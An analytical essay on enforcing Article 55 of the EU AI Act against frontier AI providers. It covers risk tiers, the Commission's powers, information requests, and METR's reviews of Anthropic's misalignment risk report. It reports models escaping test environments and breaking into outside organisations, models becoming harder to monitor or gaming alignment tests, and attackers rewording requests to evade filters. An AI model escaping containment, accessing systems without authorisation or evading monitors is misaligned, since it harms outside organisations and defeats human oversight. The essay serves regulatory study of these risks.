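Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a frontier model to assess whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, a risk that data protection authorities have little reason to examine under the GDPR. The European Commission has been able to check these assessments since 2 August 2026. In the first four months, it sent AI companies several rounds of questions. By 6 December it had not announced an evaluation of any model, formal proceedings or a fine.

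### The four duties in Article 55

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. These risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A model that lets thousands of people attack hospital computers probably creates such a risk, unlike a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice.

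Providers of these models must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

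Point (b), in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" now matters because the first incidents happened during testing.

The duties depend on each other. A provider cannot choose sensible safeguards without testing what the model can do. It also cannot rely on those safeguards if its security is weak, because a thief who copies the model's files can run it without the provider's filters.

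Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. A provider that signs must first write a framework, a general policy for all its most capable models. In it, the provider explains how it identifies and analyses risks, when it tests models during development, what level of risk it accepts and which safeguards it uses. The provider must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

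Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. Each signatory must also look for other systemic risks itself.

The framework must set out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. An official can check these arrangements more easily than whether a model is safe, much as NIS2 lets an authority check whether a board approved the security policy.

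For each model, the provider then writes a model report and normally gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the test results, describes the safeguards and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, although the Code makes exceptions, for example where the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The provider must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

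The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

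The row on cybersecurity breaches goes further than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident covers the other three kinds of harm but does not mention cyberattacks. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its models' intrusion into another company's systems in July 2026, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The second claim is plausible because, under the Act's definition, a provider outside the Code could argue that no serious incident had occurred if a model broke into a company and read its files without damaging anything.

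### From a possible cyberattack to an accepted risk

A provider must address the risk that its model helps people carry out cyberattacks, because this is one of the four listed risks. It would start by writing down scenarios, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's computer systems.

The provider then tests what the model can do. The tests should bring out the model's full abilities, so the provider gives the model suitable tools and enough time, and switches off the safeguards that an attacker might get round. It combines the results with other evidence, such as reports of real attacks, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

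The Code requires the provider to define tiers of risk that it can measure, based at least partly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie above what the model can already do. The Code does not prescribe the tiers, but a provider might choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks to a beginner | Training to refuse malicious requests |
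| 2 | Break into a small, weakly defended network unaided | Filters, and suspension of accounts that misuse the model |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended company network unaided | Access only for organisations the provider has vetted |

Suppose the provider tests a model that is somewhat behind the best on the market. The model breaks into the small network in 16 of 20 attempts and into the well-defended one in none of 20. These results place it in tier 2, but the classification is somewhat uncertain. A model that could break into the well-defended network 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20. The Code requires a safety margin for this uncertainty, so the provider should run more tests or introduce some of the tier 3 safeguards early.

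The safeguards also have to withstand people who try to defeat them. If a filter misses one malicious request in 100 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Suspending the account after five blocked attempts reduces the chance to about 5%. But an attacker with 20 accounts again has a 63% chance, so the provider may also have to check who its users are. A provider that reports only that its filter blocks 99% of malicious requests leaves out most of what the AI Office needs to know.

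None of this helps if somebody steals the model, so the provider must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, such as criminal groups and dishonest employees, and protect the model against them.

Finally, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must not go ahead as planned, but can add safeguards and reassess the risk, restrict who may use the model, or keep it off the market.

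This procedure's weakness is that the provider also decides what "acceptable" means. It has to justify its criteria, but the Code sets no maximum for the probability of a successful attack or for the amount of damage, so a company could choose lenient tiers and meet them easily. The AI Office can reject a poor justification and compare companies' tiers, but the comparison will not reveal the leniency if all the companies choose lenient tiers.

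### Signing the Code, or doing without it

Signing a code of practice gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not immunity. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the German firm DATUREX GmbH, providers may rely on a code until a European harmonised standard is available. Only such a standard creates a "presumption of conformity", which the Commission would have to rebut.

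The practical benefits of signing are probably greater than the legal ones. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that has not signed must show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

The Code therefore influences even companies that reject it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so this account comes from the companies' side. Under that approach, a provider that hasn't signed can leave out risk tiers, but it can hardly go without some method of deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

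The Code's main signatories joined in the summer of 2025 and include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, but companies can still join.

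### The Commission's powers, from questions to a recall

| What the Commission can do | Article | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | When the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Require mitigation measures | 93 | When an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk |
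| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Make a provider's commitments binding | 93 | When the provider offers them during a structured dialogue |
| Impose a fine of up to 3% of turnover | 101 | After an intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to provide information, give access or take a required measure |

A panel of independent scientists can start this process by alerting the Commission about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert. The alert allows the Commission to ask for information, evaluate the model and request measures.

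The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, makes the power to evaluate models quite far-reaching. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers it runs on, and can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, so that the company can't learn the questions and prepare the model for them.

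The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A company might challenge this, because the Act's articles on these models do not mention interim measures and the regulation is only supposed to settle procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model.

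Ordinarily, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving those findings.

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provision allows the Commission to ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it omits Article 55. To require better safeguards against systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. It can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without doing either.

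The legislature may have wanted orders about systemic risk to rest on tests of the model itself, which would be reasonable. But if a provider wrote a poor risk assessment, as Temu did under the DSA, the Commission would have a clearer power to fine it than to demand a better one. In practice, the Commission would probably get a better one through commitments. A provider can offer mitigation measures in a structured dialogue with the AI Office (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks such commitments or if the risks change significantly.

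A second oddity is that Article 93 does not repeat the condition of a serious and substantiated concern for its most drastic power, the power to withdraw or recall a model. The general principle of proportionality still applies, so a court would almost certainly not let the Commission recall a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a better filter.

### The first requests, in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

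In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies. She confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. The questions on safety had three topics:

- **Security:** how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including by protecting the buildings and computers where they keep it.
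- **External evaluation:** how much access companies give to outside testers, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how companies keep watch over the use of a model after its release.

These topics correspond roughly to points (d), (a) and (b) of Article 55. All three concern what the company does. The Commission did not ask companies to prove that their models are safe enough, which would have been much harder to do and to assess. Virkkunen explained that it did not write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

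The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 AI companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. These cases should be easier, since an official can see at once whether a summary exists. The Romanian cybersecurity authority similarly began with an organisation that had failed to register.

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv.

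### The incidents and what followed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed a similar incident involving three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

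OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face incident, according to Herbosch. OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a mid-October Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

"Insufficient" here means that the documents left questions open, not that the Commission found the companies' safeguards inadequate. The word also has a legal meaning in Article 92, which allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Documents that a company volunteers are not gathered under Article 91, so the Commission had to make formal requests if it wanted to use that route. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without showing that any information was missing.

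The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October and contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to explain every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

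Asking for every instance is sensible, because companies may not announce every incident. The question about changes since then matters because the article on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026, and the Hugging Face incident happened in July. The duties had applied for almost a year by then, but fining a company for conduct that carried no fine at the time would probably violate the rule against retroactive penalties. The UK regulator likewise penalised Marriott only for failings after the GDPR took effect. If OpenAI had corrected its test procedures by 1 August, a fine for the original failure would be hard to defend.

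*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does Article 55 cover a model in testing?

The incidents occurred during internal tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those at all.

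The argument against coverage starts from the definitions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) also excludes from the Act's scope research, testing and development before market release. If an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, it has no provider whom Article 55 could bind. A court will also hesitate to extend the text beyond its wording when a breach can lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

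The argument that the duty applies before release relies on Article 55(1)(b), which expressly includes risks that stem from "the development" of a model. That phrase would add little if the duty began only at release. Article 52 supports the same reading, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before the model is finished. The Act's preamble also describes risk management as covering a model's entire lifecycle.

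The other side can answer that development continues after release, because companies keep updating their models. It can also read "development" as referring to the cause of a problem, so that if a flaw arose in training, the provider must still deal with it after the model goes on sale.

Supporters of coverage have two more arguments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model which a company builds into its own system can count as placed on the market. In addition, the exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. These arguments support covering an unreleased model that a company uses for its everyday work, but they are weaker for one it is only testing, because the recital that contains the exception also leaves out models used solely for research and development before release.

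The other argument is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and these companies intended to keep their tests inside the laboratory.

The answer probably depends on whether and when the company released the model. If the company was already selling it in the EU at the time of the test, the exemption does not cover the test, because the test did not come "before" the model was placed on the market. If the company released it later, the Commission can then ask whether the provider dealt properly with the risks of development, including what went wrong in testing. If the company never released it, the exemption very likely applies, but the Commission could still examine whether the same weak test environment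 endangers models that are on the market.

Both positions have good reasons behind them. Article 55 requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, and a company that expects a fine when a test goes wrong may test or report less. The exemption presumably rests on the idea that a model in a laboratory cannot hurt outsiders, but these models did. A company could also keep its most capable model for internal use indefinitely, and on the narrow reading Article 55 would not apply to that model.

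The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory depends on the broad reading, at least for unreleased models, so formal proceedings would probably lead to the first court judgment on that reading. Virkkunen was more confident in October, when she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

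### Forty people for AI safety

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

These numbers matter more than under the GDPR, because the Commission can require mitigation only after an evaluation. If evaluating one model took six people three months, a unit of 36 could evaluate 24 models a year, provided it did nothing else. But the unit also has to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and companies release new models every few months.

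The Office may appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out evaluations, and ENISA also supports it. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because nobody outside a company can see a test that went wrong.

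Outside experts must be independent, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with a provider during the previous 12 months. Many experts in the field work for providers or are paid by them, so this could rule out many of the best-qualified people.

Campaigners want faster action. In November, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also claim that AI systems attacked European IT systems in the recent incidents. The Commission has asked the companies whether the incidents affected the EU, and in early December it was still assessing their replies.

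Four months is not slow for EU enforcement. The DSA's strictest duties first applied in late August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, that December and fined it two years later. AI models change much faster than social networks, so a decision in late 2028 would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

The letter's stronger point is that the EU should be able to verify the test results and computing power that providers report. The requests of August and October still depend on what the companies choose to write down. The Commission could check a claim about a filter by attacking the filter, and Article 92 gives it the access to do so.

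## Do these precedents carry over to frontier AI?

The older cases are a good guide to how the Commission will examine an AI developer's reasoning, but a much poorer guide to how safe a model has to be. An authority can see that a company ignored its own test results whether the company runs a shopping site or trains language models. But regulators know roughly how weak logins lead to data breaches, while nobody knows how often a model with a given ability would help someone cause a catastrophe.

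### The case for the analogy

Under both the DSA and the AI Act, the company first assesses its own systemic risks and the Commission checks the assessment. A company that disagrees with the Commission can go to the General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice, which also decided the Bulgarian tax agency case. Both laws also rest on the EU's treaty power to harmonise rules for its internal market (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). Judges who have accepted a way of reviewing risk assessments under one law would need a reason to reject it under the other.

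Most companies in the earlier cases also lost for reasons that had little to do with their technology, and an AI developer could make much the same mistakes.

| Case | What the company did | What an AI developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | Relied on general information about online shopping | Rely on published research about AI instead of testing its own model |
| AliExpress | Ran checks that dishonest sellers could evade | Test a filter only on people who are not trying to get past it |
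| France Travail | Identified safeguards but did not introduce them | Promise safeguards in its framework and release the model without them |
| Capita | Took 58 hours to act on a high-priority alert | Leave an alert about a model's behaviour unread over a weekend |

The Commission could object to any of these without first deciding how much risk from a model is acceptable.

### Where the two laws differ

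Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh nevertheless find large differences between the two definitions of systemic risk. The AI Act requires the risk to be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they consider three readings of that word. If a whole category of risk has to be new, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the risk only has to come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, almost everything qualifies. They conclude, with some regret, that a middle reading prevails, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones.

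On that reading, help with biological weapons probably counts, but even serious discrimination does not if it is just as bad in older models. The DSA reasoning about TikTok and teenagers' well-being therefore has no obvious place under Article 55 unless newer models are markedly more harmful in that respect. By contrast, the reasoning about sellers who evade AliExpress's checks applies easily to people who try to get round a model's filters.

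The AI Act also requires that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the "Union market", which the DSA does not. Hacker and colleagues want courts to read this broadly, so that harm to fundamental rights counts. A narrow reading would give AI developers a defence that platforms don't have under the DSA. It would make little difference for the gravest risks, though, because a pandemic or a long power cut would affect the market on any reading.

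They think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer law, but some of the scholars they summarise criticise both. Griffin argues that turning broad concepts like systemic risk into concrete measures involves value choices and power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Palumbo worries that the two laws delegate a lot of political discretion on a weaker democratic basis than financial regulation has. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can model the same risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, with no principled method for reconciling their models.

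The convergence problem would make it hard for the Commission to fault a developer for choosing one serious method over another. The Commission could still fault a developer that had no evidence for its conclusions, which was Temu's main difficulty.

### A catastrophe that has not happened

Data breaches are common enough to count. In the earlier example, 500 retailers without multi-factor login suffered 17 or 18 breaches a year, so a regulator with good records could measure within a few years how much the login helps. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one is about 60%, compared with 95% if each developer's yearly chance were only 0.1%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help a regulator tell the larger risk from the smaller one.

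In the Kalkar case, German judges accepted an open standard for a new type of reactor, although it had no history of accidents to judge by. But nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and estimate from the results how often a reactor will fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is even hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely learned to game them.

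Regulators can at least count near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that confirmed four cases in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation. Regulators can learn a lot from such cases about careless test environments, but much less about the chance of a disaster.

The missing record is a serious problem for any argument that depends on how likely the harm was, including the comparison of cost with expected harm. It matters less for showing that a company tested badly, because an authority can often establish that without knowing the true risk.

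### Developers who write their own standard

In its case against British Airways, the UK regulator could cite guidance from Microsoft, Citrix and two governments. Frontier AI developers write much of the equivalent guidance themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over, and gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to do the task but unwilling.

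Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they are left out and 30% if they count as failures. If the developer's stricter safeguards start at 60%, they apply only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI uses this cautious method, but another company could choose differently and describe its choice as a technical detail.

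Some choices are value judgements rather than questions of method. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. More research could show how much harder monitoring became, but not whether that was acceptable.

Developers can also revise their standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since its previous report to two of the company's risk thresholds, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may be necessary, but it leaves regulators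 with fewer promises to hold the company to.

The Commission could still judge each developer against the most effective safeguards available, as regulators can under the GDPR. If one developer has a filter that withstands determined attackers, the Commission can ask the others why their filters do not. But it can compare filters only if the developers measure them in similar ways.

### Acting before the harm

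Most large GDPR fines for weak security followed a breach, which would be far too late for irreversible harm. Other precedents show that regulators can act earlier. The Commission bought and tested products from Temu without waiting for an accident, NIS2 allows inspections at any time, and Italy's Garante blocked DeepSeek within days of its first questions. Soares reports that the Commission considers the AI Act's duties to apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If the courts agree, despite the exemption for research, the Commission could act earlier than it has in any DSA case.

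An authority would still need to find out about an incident in time, and if it relies on incident reports, it depends on the company to send them. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions on a model can say it has shut that model down and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to specify the measures they could require to prevent further incidents, such as cutting off internet access until the company has solved the problem. His approach seems right, because a condition on how a company runs its tests also protects against its next model. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has gone further and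 proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. These teams would learn of problems sooner, but the AI Office has only about 40 safety staff and could not spare many of them.

### Does Washington influence enforcement?

The Commission also has to consider how the United States will respond. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American technology companies' digital services, one day after the EU ratified a trade deal. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, reports that Brussels would not give way. In July, a group of American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The United States has used Section 301 to justify tariff threats. The lawmakers argue that the two laws treat American companies unfairly, which the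 Commission denies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Days later, after the Commission had fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU and said a tariff was under consideration, according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026).

The first three DSA fines are too few to establish whether the Commission is gentler with American companies. X did receive a smaller fine than the Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, which fits that suspicion, but its fine was for breaches of transparency rules. The Commission has also taken longer over TikTok, which has a Chinese owner, than over AliExpress.

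The Commission has continued to act since the July threats, designating ChatGPT and two other American services, questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and issuing preliminary findings against Meta.

These steps are politically easier than a large fine, so the final decisions on Meta will be better evidence. The public record so far contains evidence of strong pressure, but no DSA decision that the Commission clearly weakened or dropped because of it. A delay caused by pressure would be hard to detect, because the Commission seldom explains why a case takes as long as it does.

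The AI Act is probably more exposed to such pressure, because it covers few companies and most of the leading ones are American. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office political backing as well as money and expertise. Precedents can help only if the Commission opens a case. A charge of discrimination is harder to sustain if the Commission faults an American developer's assessment for the same reasons it faulted Temu's.

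### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tried to judge whether a developer's safety case is adequate. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic had rated this risk "low" in August, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

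The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

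They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both judgements can be right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could secretly cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that a model with that ability would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss the attempt. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of having that ability, the risk rises to 5%, even though the training and safeguards are just as good. A regulator should ask which claim the conclusion depends on, and how the company will know when that claim stops being true.

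The review also assesses the conclusion separately from the evidence for it, as the Commission could under the AI Act. METR (2026) had done the same in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with that rating, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An official could find a counting error like that without settling a scientific dispute.

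By November, METR had much more access, but some difficulties remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

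Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed such ties. The point about authority matters most to a regulator, because the Commission's powers do not depend on the developer's consent. The Commission could adopt METR's way of reasoning without accepting METR's terms of access.

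### Making safety choices comparable

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, the developer would state what it decided and why. The Office could then identify and question companies that are consistent outliers, without prescribing the answers. This would expose differences in how companies count refusals, for example, but it would not stop all of them from making the same lenient choice.

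Another approach is to have one evaluator examine several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having the same evaluator assess companies over the same period makes it easier to tell whether they differ in their safeguards or only in how they describe them. However, participation was voluntary, and a company with worse safeguards might decline.

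Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could help set standards, and everyone could see whether the evaluators are competent.

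The redactions in November show how hard this will be. The AI Office could receive the full evidence and publish a summary in a common format, but outsiders would then have to trust the Office's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid. Some comparisons would reveal few secrets, though. The Office could ask every developer to report its results on the same dangerous-capability test in three ways, counting refusals as successes, counting them as failures and leaving them out.
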